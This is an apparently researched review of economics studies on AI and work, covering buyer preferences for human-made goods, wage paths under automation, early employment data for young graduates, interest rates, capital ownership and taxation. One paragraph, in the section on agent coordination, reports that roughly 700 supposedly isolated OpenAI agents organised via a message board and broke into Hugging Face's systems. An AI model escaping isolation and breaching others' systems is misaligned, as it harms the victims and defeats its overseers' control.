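People's opinions of AI-written work may not match what they will pay for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI, then measured how much money they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. According to Stuff (2025), participants offered as much money and time for the story labelled as AI as for the one labelled as human, although almost 40 per cent said afterwards that they would have paid less for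 the AI-labelled story.

How strongly people appear to prefer human art to AI-generated art may depend on how they are asked to compare the two. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports conflicting results from two experiments. The preference for human art was clearer when 102 people had to choose between two works than when 250 people rated art on a scale.

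The largest of these experiments, with 1,025 participants, created a small market for computer games (Conlon and Schwardmann 2026, *Creative destruction*). Amateurs and creative professionals improved a basic game by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, testing the game between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one set of instructions and could not test the result. Buyers then said how much of their own bonus they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game instead of the basic one for at least a minute.

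In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by amateurs. In a later study, buyers also offered less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. Conlon and Schwardmann told only some buyers who had designed each game, and the others could not tell the AI's games from the human ones. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

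This is good evidence that a "human-designed" label will not protect ordinary creative products. But the human designers had also used AI, as buyers could see from the labels, so anyone who wanted a game made entirely by a person could not get one. The buyers also never met the designers and played each game for only about a minute.

An experiment with art prints, which Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, gave a different result. People bid for prints that the researchers described as human-made or AI-made, and as the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints and 21 per cent to that of AI-made ones. These percentages measure what exclusivity adds, not how much more people pay for human work. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas says that people valued the human-made print much more highly. He also says that the number of copies made no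 difference for AI prints, which conflicts with the 21 per cent in his essay.

Buyers may therefore pay for a human maker when they own a unique object and feel some connection to the artist. All these experiments involve things to own, read or play, rather than nursing, teaching or therapy, the services that Imas's argument depends on most.

### How long would the law reserve jobs for people?

Laws can keep people in some jobs regardless of what buyers prefer. Courts need judges and jurors, voters elect human representatives, and many documents need a licensed professional's signature. Clients also pay lawyers partly to have someone take responsibility for the advice.

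Signing off on work is probably the easiest of these roles to replace. A signature gives the client someone to hold responsible if the work is bad, but an AI company with enough money or insurance could also pay damages. Judges and elected officials are different in that people may accept their decisions partly because another person, subject to the same laws, made them. An AI would not meet that condition even if it reached better verdicts.

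One participant in *What remains scarce after AGI* calls all these protections "transitional", arguing that societies that let AI govern would be more efficient and would outcompete the rest. This is a guess about long-run politics. Voters might refuse to give up human government even if it is less efficient, and a country can survive without being the most efficient.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* warns that experts have repeatedly been wrong about which tasks machines could not do. For example, economists once thought machines could do only routine work. A law that reserves a task for people can stay in place as machines improve, but only as long as those who can change the law want to keep it.

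Even a permanent rule reserving work for humans may protect few jobs. If AI drafts every ruling and a judge only approves them, one judge can handle the caseload of many. The law would still require a judge for each case, but courts would need fewer judges. A judge with no time to check the drafts would also not really be deciding the cases.

### Is this pay for productivity or a transfer?

If a fan pays 50 to hear a singer, the singer has produced something worth 50 to the fan, which is a marginal product in the ordinary sense. This is true even if a machine could make the same sound, because the fan wanted to hear that singer.

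When the law requires a person to do a job, the pay can exceed what the client would choose to spend on it. Suppose AI drafts a contract for $5, and the law requires a lawyer's signature that costs $100. If the client would have paid $20 for a lawyer's check anyway, $20 pays for a service and the other $80 is a transfer from the client to the lawyer. Sometimes part of the extra pay buys protection for others, as when an engineer's signature on a bridge design protects the people who will cross it.

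Spending on status falls somewhere between the two. The worker provides what the buyer wants, but if the buyer mainly enjoys having what others cannot, other people's disappointment offsets part of the buyer's gain, even though GDP counts the full price.

Buyers might also pay extra to support human workers, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this. Buyers who were told that their money would go to the game's human designer did not pay more than those who were told it would not.

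Designers also valued the work itself. At the start of a task, 92 per cent were willing to pay something to design a game rather than skip it, although this partly reflects the bonus they hoped to earn. Some activities could thus continue as hobbies after people stop being paid for them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, therefore distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing roles that people value.

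### A labour market without scarce skills

In such a labour market, pay would depend more on tastes, status and rules than on skills that machines lack. Skill would still matter where buyers compare people with each other. Computers play chess better than any person, yet audiences spend more on watching people play than on watching computers, and they want to see the best players. Training more players would not create more champions. Trammell warns that labour could keep a noticeable share of income only because of a few stars, while typical workers received very little.

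Care work would probably spread income more widely than spectator sport, because a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time while millions can watch the same match. The average worker's pay would then depend heavily on whether people with money wanted human carers or human celebrities.

Economists studying a market for relational work would need to know what buyers will pay to keep a person in a job, as well as which of its tasks AI can do. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas proposes asking people how much they value a service when machines do every task and when a human does one of them. He says nobody has collected such data across occupations.

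## What can labour-market data show while the change is under way?

Employment and wage figures would give good warning of some transitions to AGI and very little of others, depending largely on what holds automation back. Firms may lack the compute to run machines that could already do the work, or they may have plenty of compute but not know how to automate the work.

### Two routes to the same wage

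In Restrepo's model, both routes end at the same wage, the value of the compute needed to replace a worker. When compute is the limit, adjustment is gradual. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers' pay dips as they shift towards harder tasks, but total wages keep rising. Firms automate a skill's last task only once the wage has reached what the compute would cost, so pay does not drop at that point.

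When a lack of algorithms limits automation, firms automate each task as soon as somebody finds a method, and employment in that task falls at once. Workers' pay can jump up or down as long as they have other tasks to move to. When their last human-only task is automated, their pay always drops, because they lose the premium they earned for doing essential work that only humans could do.

The earlier example of an economy with 100 workers and two tasks, design and care, shows the difference. In the middle column of the table, machines can do care work from the start, and replacing each worker takes 40 units of compute. In the last column, nobody knows how to automate care work until the economy has 96,000 units of compute.

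| Units of compute | Wage when compute is the limit | Wage when algorithms are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 16,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 96,000, before the discovery | 1 | 4.9 |
| 96,000, after the discovery | 1 | 1 |

The columns are identical up to 4,000 units, so wage data from that period could not show which route the economy was on. Beyond that point, workers in the last column earn much more, until one discovery cuts their pay by about 80 per cent. High and rising pay in an occupation may therefore mean only that it is the last bottleneck.

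"Gradual" here means without jumps, not necessarily slow. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, a task that needs 27 times too much compute today becomes worth automating in three years, even with no new chips. Restrepo assumes that firms adopt a working method immediately, but slow adoption would spread a sudden drop in pay over several years. Rapid self-improvement would probably combine the two routes, with automated researchers constantly finding new methods and the supply of chips determining which of them firms could afford to use.

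### Why better AI might change little at first

Fairlie and Wu (2026) report in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay published by Google DeepMind's institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) offer one explanation for the delay. They argue that tests of a single AI agent are a poor guide to economic change because organisations, not individuals, compete in markets.

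The model in the accompanying paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding, and it raises a firm's output whatever the firm's size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before its members get in each other's way. In the paper's worked example, output per member is highest when the number of members is

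1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is their average coordination. The best size is 6 when c is 0.75, about 16 when it is 0.9 and about 57 when it is 0.97. When c is above one, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member.

The example also shows how people can beat an AI that is better than most of them. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Weak skills hold back the whole product, so each working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so adding copies does not fill the gaps.

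Imas and colleagues think that today's agents are also bad at working together. They cite tests in which systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because agents lost track of context or worked at cross purposes. In another of their examples, from July 2026, around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. This was a failure of control, and the agents shared false beliefs about how they were being graded, but they did organise themselves on a large scale. Slow adoption and weak links would also leave the economy looking unchanged, so a lack of change in the labour market does not show that poor coordination is the cause.

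### Would wages move first?

Imas predicts in his Substack note on the project that AI will probably affect wages before market structure or employment. The worked example, which shows how this could happen, has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help others work together. Without AI, the coders and writers earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41.

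Firms then gain access to an AI that matches the average person at the tasks and at coordination. Output rises and prices fall, so the coders' and writers' pay falls to 2.90 and the coordinators' to 1.30, but all fourteen people keep their jobs. If AI becomes better than anyone at both tasks while its coordination stays the same, pay falls to 0.39 and 0.48, and AI firms are still no larger than before. Market structure changes only when AI coordination passes 1. A single giant AI firm then supplies the larger of the example's two markets, and some coordinators lose their jobs.

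This order of events depends on wages being free to fall. In the example, people stop working only if they would earn less than 0.25. When Imas and colleagues study job losses, they raise this floor to 1, and wages no longer fall before jobs are lost, so wage data can't be used as an advance warning. In one case, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces all its coders and writers as AI gets better at their tasks, while their pay stays at the floor throughout. In the other, AI gets better at coordination until firms without people become cheaper than firms without AI. All twelve coders and writers then lose their jobs at once, and what remains of their pay above the floor disappears at the same time.

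Minimum wages, unemployment benefits and employers' reluctance to cut pay put a floor under wages in real labour markets. Freelancers' rates might therefore fall early, while salaried workers would more likely see fewer vacancies. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from their model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

### What had happened to young workers by mid-2026?

So far, the clearest change is in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026 revision) uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of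 economy-wide job losses.

According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed 40 per cent of jobs and grew by 10 per cent in the rest. Relative to the rest, employment in the most exposed jobs therefore fell by 19 per cent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of the most exposed jobs have disappeared.

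It is also unclear how fast the gap is growing. The Indian Express puts it at 13 per cent a year earlier, while *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report from Newsit, gives 15 per cent for July 2025. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses data up to September 2025, gives 16 per cent after allowing for other changes at each firm.

The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human work. Base pay hardly changed. Imas predicts the opposite order, with pay falling before employment, but this result does not refute him because base pay leaves out bonuses and freelance rates and covers only people who have jobs. If firms stop hiring the candidates they would have paid least, average pay can stay steady even as demand for workers weakens.

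Fairlie and Wu did not find the effect in unemployment. They used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in education. This group's unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work. So Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no spike, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They also found no significant increase in 2026 on a wider measure that included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, which raised the rate by nearly two points.

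Both results can be true. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and works in a café instead counts as employed, but still adds to the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. The household survey also includes far fewer recent graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment. If AI is pushing graduates into worse jobs, their earnings a few years after graduating would be a better measure of it than unemployment.

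### Is AI the cause?

Remote work is one rival explanation. A firm whose staff work from home may find it harder to train beginners and so prefer experienced people. Many jobs that can be done from home are also ones that chatbots handle well, so the two causes are hard to separate. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their gap remained when they controlled for remote work, but the control would miss any influence of remote work that their measure didn't capture.

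They also tested other explanations, but the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for exposure to higher interest rates. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek account of the study, adds that by November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position. The later decline therefore did more than reverse a pandemic hiring boom.

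Other checks weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of the differences began before generative AI, and the effect is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring are more sensitive to the choice of method, according to InfoCom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe the gap as an early indicator and do not claim that AI caused it. AI is probably part of the explanation, since the decline is concentrated where AI replaces work, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it contributes.

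### AI improves in months, workers move over years

Interpreting labour-market data takes much longer than publishing it. Fairlie and Wu published results for August in September, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues published results through June about six weeks after the month ended. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap in August 2025. A year later, economists still disagree about its cause.

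AI changes a great deal in the time economists spend debating a single cohort of graduates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a rate of improvement at which software efficiency doubles in less than eight months. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about as quickly. These figures measure inputs to AI, not its usefulness at work.

Workers adjust slowly even to a shock that has stopped growing. The standard example is the China trade shock, the surge in Chinese exports to the United States after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the surge levelled off around 2010, but the worst-hit areas still had lower employment rates almost a decade later. Many people who lost factory jobs neither moved away nor found similar work nearby.

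Office workers displaced by AI may do better than factory workers displaced by Chinese imports, because they tend to have more education and to live in cities with a wider range of employers. Many of the factory workers lived in towns that depended on one industry. But AI might also take over the work that office workers move into, which Chinese imports did not do to factory workers. If AI software kept improving at its recent rate for the ten years that a labour market can take to adjust, its efficiency would rise about 59,000-fold.

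### Why estimates from past automation may mislead

A study of robots or looms measures what happened when machines took over some tasks while people could still move to others. Tawil reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues AI is different because it threatens junior staff in many fields at once and is quickly overcoming its weaknesses. Imas and colleagues add that a skilled AI, unlike a skilled person, can be copied by firms for the cost of the compute. Copying removes the extra pay people earn for scarce skills. Earlier machines also had to operate inside firms run by people, while AI agents might one day form their own firms.

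The usual way of measuring automation's effect on employment could also fail. Economists often compare occupations that are more exposed to automation with those that are less exposed. If AI became able to do most work, the less exposed occupations would lose jobs too. Suppose employment fell by 40 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 35 per cent in the others. The gap, as *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* measures it, would be about 8 per cent, less than half of today's 19, even though more than a third of all jobs had gone. Total employment would show the losses, but it also falls in recessions, so the cause might not be clear for some time.

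Relying on history could also lead analysts to underestimate new work, because AI may create it faster than earlier technologies did. A comparison of existing occupations would miss jobs that did not exist when the researchers drew up their list.

### Would interest rates rise first?

Investors trade on what they expect, so financial markets could react to AI before employment does. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Firms borrowing to build data centres would push it up further.

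The textbook formula is

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent. If everyone were certain that growth would be 2 per cent for five years and then 20 per cent for the next five, it would average 11 per cent, and a ten-year bond would have to pay about 12 per cent a year.

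Interest rates would rise much less if investors were uncertain. If they gave that boom a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expected normal growth, the bond would pay only about 3.6 per cent. Even with a one-in-two chance, it would pay about 6.5 per cent. The effect is small because money is worth most to people in the futures where they are not rich, so those futures largely determine the bond's price. A rise from 3 to 3.6 per cent could just as easily come from government borrowing or a change in central bank policy. Calm bond markets are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon, but investors may still give it some chance.

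Interest rates might stay low even if investors did expect a boom, because rates depend on how much savers expect their own consumption to grow. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI want to save more, which pushes rates down. Owners who plan to reinvest nearly all their profits do not expect to spend much more for years. Rates also depend on θ. Trammell argues that inventors will keep creating new things to buy, which implies that money would stay valuable to rich people and θ would be smaller.

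Fear of a catastrophe could push interest rates up, since people who think they may not survive have little reason to save, so a rise could reflect either hope or alarm. Once a boom was under way, rates would almost certainly rise, because few people would lend to a government at 3 per cent if a data centre reliably earned 20 per cent. Rates are least reliable as a signal in the years before a boom, when a warning would be most useful.

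### Investment and the price of compute

Spending on data centres shows what AI companies and their backers expect to earn. Tawil reports that, by some measures, the current building programme is larger in relative terms than any earlier infrastructure boom except the railways. But a company might build a data centre to replace office workers, to sell them better software or to keep up with a rival. Many railway investors lost money on lines that the economy did not yet need. A boom is therefore only weak evidence for an acceleration that depends on more chips, though a collapse in investment would be strong evidence against one.

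The rental price of compute could help analysts tell which of Restrepo's two routes the economy is on. The price falls steadily as supply grows if compute is the limit, but it can jump if algorithms are the limit, because a new method gives existing chips a valuable new use. When firms become able to automate care in the two-task economy with 96,000 units of compute, the rent on each unit rises about fivefold and the wage falls by four-fifths.

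Analysts could track the hourly rent of an old type of chip. The rent should fall as better chips arrive, so a lasting rise would suggest that software was making the chip more useful faster than factories could add new ones. A shortage of electricity, or AI companies renting more chips to train their models, could also raise the rent. And if the rent jumps on the same day that wages fall, it confirms the change too late for anyone to prepare.

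### Testing AI directly

Direct tests of AI could give earlier warning, though their results vary greatly with what they measure. Tawil describes two tests with results from March 2026. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks that take people seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT 5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's in 83 per cent of cases. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system matched the human standard only 4.17 per cent of the time.

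Newer models have replaced those systems, so the scores are out of date, but the difference between them is still informative. Employers usually pay for finished projects, so a rapid rise in scores on the second test would be a better sign of coming job losses than a few more points on the first.

Imas thinks researchers should also track how well agents work together, which most tests ignore. They could give the same project and the same amount of compute first to one agent and then to a hundred. If the hundred consistently produced more, the limit on firm size in his model would be starting to weaken.

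Measures of AI research inside the laboratories could give the earliest warning if they track results as well as activity. At Anthropic, the amount of code engineers merge has risen much faster than the pace of AI development.

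## Who would receive the income if wages became a small share of it?

If machines did nearly all work, most income would go to their owners. Living standards would then depend on how much people owned of the AI firms, chips, power stations and land. They would also depend on the return people earned on their wealth and how much of that return they saved, which matter little to most families today.

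Suppose two people start with equal wealth, live entirely on income from capital and earn a return of 20 per cent a year. One saves 90 per cent of that income and the other saves half. Their wealth grows by 18 and 10 per cent a year, so after 30 years the first has about eight times as much as the second. At a return of 5 per cent, the first would have less than twice as much. With the higher return, even the second person ends up with 17 times their starting wealth, but someone who starts with nothing gains nothing from either return.

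### Who owns the capital now?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) collects figures on inequality in the United States. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

Ownership of the companies that would run an automated economy is even more concentrated. The richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households own, the next 9 per cent hold 39 per cent, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. About half of that last group's wealth is housing, which Trammell and Patel think would gain little from automation because a cheap house is no use for building robots. Most of the value of that housing is also not in the land. The price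 of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Growth could make up for some of this. If the poorer half of a country now receives 15 per cent of all income, but would receive only 1 per cent if income were distributed in line with share ownership, total income would have to grow to 15 times its current size for them to be as well off as before.

### Would the gap keep growing?

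In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers. Full automation would remove this correction, because robots could use the extra tools.

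Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would then settle at a high level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no losses of wealth, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. They expect the last two conditions to fail. The fastest-growing firms are often private, which keeps small investors out, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Founders of new firms now displace some old fortunes, but this would stop if AI systems that investors already owned founded the new firms instead. Family trusts could also prevent heirs from spending their inheritance. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

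Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) identifies two claims in the essay, that labour's share will go to zero and that only such a tax can contain the result. It also lists issues that people in the debate tend to conflate, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. It is useful to separate the two claims because a labour share of zero does not determine how widely people own capital. Trammell himself has since questioned the first claim, arguing in a later essay for Forethought that labour can keep a large share if people tire of machine-made goods.

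The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Piketty was wrong about the past but objects to the forecast's assumptions, some of which he considers unlikely to hold. The forecast assumes that AI will lock in a stable world where heirs keep what they inherit, that large investors will keep earning more than small ones, and that the universe will keep supporting human life. A reader commenting on the original essay also objects that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems will know more about than human investors do, so the AIs may end up owning the capital instead of today's rich families.

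These replies weaken the essay more as a prediction about the next century than as an account of the next few decades. Ownership is already unequal, and that would matter as soon as the labour share fell substantially, whether or not fortunes lasted for generations.

The claim about unequal returns is less secure. In the conversation with Imas that Patel published, Trammell says that buying a broad share of the economy is already fairly easy. He says that private firms make up well under 20 per cent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably sell shares to the public soon. He expects investing to keep getting easier for small savers. Differences in saving would still increase inequality, as in the example of the two savers, who earn the same return.

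### When could automation pay for itself?

Workers help to pay for automation through their pension funds and bank deposits. If automation cuts wages, it also cuts this saving, and so might slow itself down. In the theoretical paper *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (6 October 2026), Edhan and Hellman ask when automation would stop needing workers' savings, a point they call breakaway.

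The model economy uses ordinary capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does a worker's tasks but which investors can own and multiply like a machine. Breakaway happens when the owners of capital and artificial labour save enough to maintain the whole system and keep automating new tasks at a required pace.

For example, suppose total income is 100. Ordinary capital earns 30, and people and artificial labour share the other 70. Owners save 40 per cent of their income, and continued automation costs 25. If artificial labour earns 14, owners receive 44 and save 17.6, so workers' savings have to cover the remaining 7.4. If artificial labour earns 35, owners receive 65 and save 26, which is enough to cover the full cost. People still earn 35 per cent of all income in that case, so breakaway can come long before human work disappears.

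Breakaway can happen even if output falls, which Edhan and Hellman treat as one of their main results. If the shift to artificial labour had reduced total income to 98, with the same division, the owners would still save about 25.5. This result depends, however, on automation continuing at a pace that the model takes as given. Firms that automated only when a machine was cheaper would have no reason to take steps that lowered output.

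Breakaway may also not last, because each advance in automation has to add enough to the owners' saving to pay for the next one, which costs more. In the paper's simplest case, the cost of automating at a constant pace is inversely proportional to the share of tasks left to people, so it is five times as high when people do 10 per cent of tasks as when they do half.

A different threshold determines whether workers' total income rises or falls. If the amount of ordinary capital stays fixed, more artificial labour lowers workers' income when the elasticity of substitution between people and artificial labour is above 1/α, and raises it when the elasticity is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that ordinary capital earns. This is Trammell and Korinek's rule for scarce land, with ordinary capital in place of land, so the threshold is again about 3.3 when α is 0.3. If ordinary capital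 grew as fast as artificial labour, workers' income would rise at any finite elasticity, as long as machines took over no further tasks.

Edhan and Hellman also distinguish total labour income from pay per job. In their model, a job survives if at least one of its core tasks needs a person. If every job has five core tasks, 41 per cent of jobs survive when machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, but only 5 per cent when machines can do 99 per cent. Near full automation, jobs and total labour income shrink at the same rate, so average income in the surviving jobs can hold steady or rise. Good pay among people who still have work would therefore be weak evidence that workers as a group were doing well.

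The paper contains no estimates from data, so it gives no date for breakaway. It also does not specify who owns the artificial labour. The owners' 65 in the example could go to a few billionaires or to every citizen's pension fund, and the condition for breakaway would be the same if the recipients saved the same share.

### Would AI developers keep the profits?

The owner of a chip or a power station earns an ordinary return, which falls as rivals build more. A company with the only working AGI could charge far more than its costs until a rival caught up. Competition between AI developers would lower prices and remove these monopoly profits, but the owners of chips, robots and power stations would still earn a return. AI could therefore become cheap for everyone while most income still went to a minority.

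In the conversation with Patel, Imas compares two technologies that everyone uses. Most of the benefits of electricity went to its users rather than to the power companies, while social media platforms kept the profits. Trammell and Patel add in their essay that the developers of a new technology have usually kept little of its value. Railways, for example, enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who owned the lines.

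Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the main reason to expect AI to resemble electricity. Imas argues that if they stay six to nine months behind the best closed models, everyone will have AGI within months of its arrival. The lag is hypothetical, and he cites no measurement of it.

A constant lag would also matter more if AI improved faster. At the recent rate, software efficiency triples each year, so a nine-month lead means software about 2.3 times as efficient. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would mean software nearly 4,000 times as efficient. Developers of open models could use AI to speed up their own research, but they would need chips for it. Patel says that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although better chips have come out since. That suggests the owners of scarce hardware are already receiving part of the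 gain, regardless of who writes the best software.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Firms can copy the software onto all available hardware, so hardware limits output. The share of income going to physical capital, including chips and robots, then approaches 100%, and the share going to AI software approaches zero. This result assumes that each input is paid roughly according to its contribution to output. A developer without competitors could limit the supply of its software to keep the price high.

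In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI than competing suppliers would, so firms adopt less of it and it displaces fewer workers. Wages are less unequal than under competition, but total output is smaller. Just after adoption begins, a tax on the monopolist's profits raises too little to compensate the workers whom AI replaces, so the government also has to tax the engineers who build it. Later, the profits grow large enough that taxing them alone can pay for the compensation.

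Trammell points out in the same conversation that competition also has a drawback, because only a company with a large lead can slow down for safety without being overtaken. He suggests combining a large lead with wide ownership by having the leading company sell its shares to the public.

### What happens to a tax system built on wages?

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than dividends and capital gains, so a shift of income from workers to owners reduces revenue relative to the size of the economy. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, and total income is 100. With a labour share of 60 per cent, the government collects 24. If the labour share falls to 10 per cent, it collects 16.5.

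Raising the tax rate on capital income to about 23 per cent would restore revenue to 24. The larger problem is that people who have lost their wages would need more help. Replacing half of the lost wages would cost another 25, which would require a rate of about 51 per cent. Growth would make this easier. If total income doubled, even the old rates would collect 33, more than the original 24, and owners paying 51 per cent would still keep more than they do today.

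Patel raises the worry that AI might displace many people before it creates enough wealth to support them, which the researcher Molly Kinder calls the "messy middle". Trammell thinks this could happen only in a narrow range of cases, since AI good enough to replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow fast. Imas worries more about a slow decline. American telephone operators lost their jobs to automation over about twenty years, and many ended up in worse-paid work, but there was no national emergency. He notes that governments acted quickly in the pandemic because the emergency was obvious.

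### Should governments tax capital when growth depends on it?

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove one of the usual objections to heavy taxes. Governments now let people keep much of their earnings to encourage hard work and enterprise, but that reason would no longer apply if machines did the work.

But another objection, that redistribution slows growth, would become more serious. Today a lower saving rate makes a country somewhat poorer without permanently slowing its growth, which comes mainly from better technology. In an economy of machines that build machines, growth depends directly on how much people reinvest. At a return of 20 per cent with 90 per cent saved, capital grows by 18 per cent a year. If the government takes a quarter of the income and the recipients spend it all, growth falls to 13.5 per cent. After 30 years the economy is about 45 times larger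 than at the start, but less than a third of the size it would have been. People who own nothing are still clearly better off, because they receive a quarter of the smaller economy's income instead of none.

The loss of growth comes from spending the tax revenue, so governments could avoid some of the loss by investing the revenue instead. In the breakaway example, a 10 per cent tax on the owners' income would cut their saving from 26 to 23.4, below the 25 that automation needs. If the government used the money to buy shares for its citizens, and they kept the shares and reinvested most of the income, total saving need not fall, but they would have to wait longer for the cash.

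Taxing consumption is another way to protect investment. According to Growiec and colleagues, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood found that consumption taxes could do most of the redistribution while the labour share was falling. These taxes would fail later if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. They also do little about the concentration of ownership. Under a 50 per cent consumption tax, an owner who earns 100 and spends 5 pays only 2.5 and accumulates the rest.

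Capital can also move abroad to avoid tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At 20 per cent, this takes just over two years. The shift is faster still when equipment loses value quickly, and AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value each year. Robot factories could also move more freely, because they would not need to stay near skilled workers.

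International agreement could limit this capital flight. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America. Trammell and Patel doubt that such pressure would keep working, because a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so a tax on them cannot raise more than that. Inheritance taxes may also do less harm than a general tax on capital. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving.

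### Which policies still work without jobs?

Retraining, wage insurance (which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job) and wage subsidies all depend on someone wanting to hire the worker. They could help people a great deal while AI is replacing some occupations and creating others, but could do almost nothing for people if no employer would pay them enough to live on.

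| Policy | Problem it solves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Workers lack the skills for the jobs available | AI may take the new job before training ends |
| Wage insurance | The new job pays less than the old one | Pays nothing to people who find no job |
| Wage subsidy | Employers offer too little to live on | Needs employers with a use for people |
| Universal basic income | People have too little money | Someone has to fund it every year |
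| Tax on capital or compute | Owners receive most of the income | Capital can leave, and growth may slow |
| Tax on land | Governments need revenue that cannot flee | Natural resources earn little today |
| Tax on AI use | AI developers make large profits | Raises little if software becomes cheap |
| Public or broad ownership | Most people own little capital | Takes years to pay, and may hold the wrong firms |

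Growiec and colleagues compare most of the policies that do not depend on jobs. They conclude that in an economy where AI can do all essential work, only policies aimed at physical capital, including chips and robots, would have a lasting effect in reducing inequality. A tax on each use of an AI model could help at first, but would raise less and less as software's share of income shrank. The government could also auction permits to build chips and robots and pay out the proceeds. In their model, this works like a tax on compute but is harder to evade because firms pay before they build.

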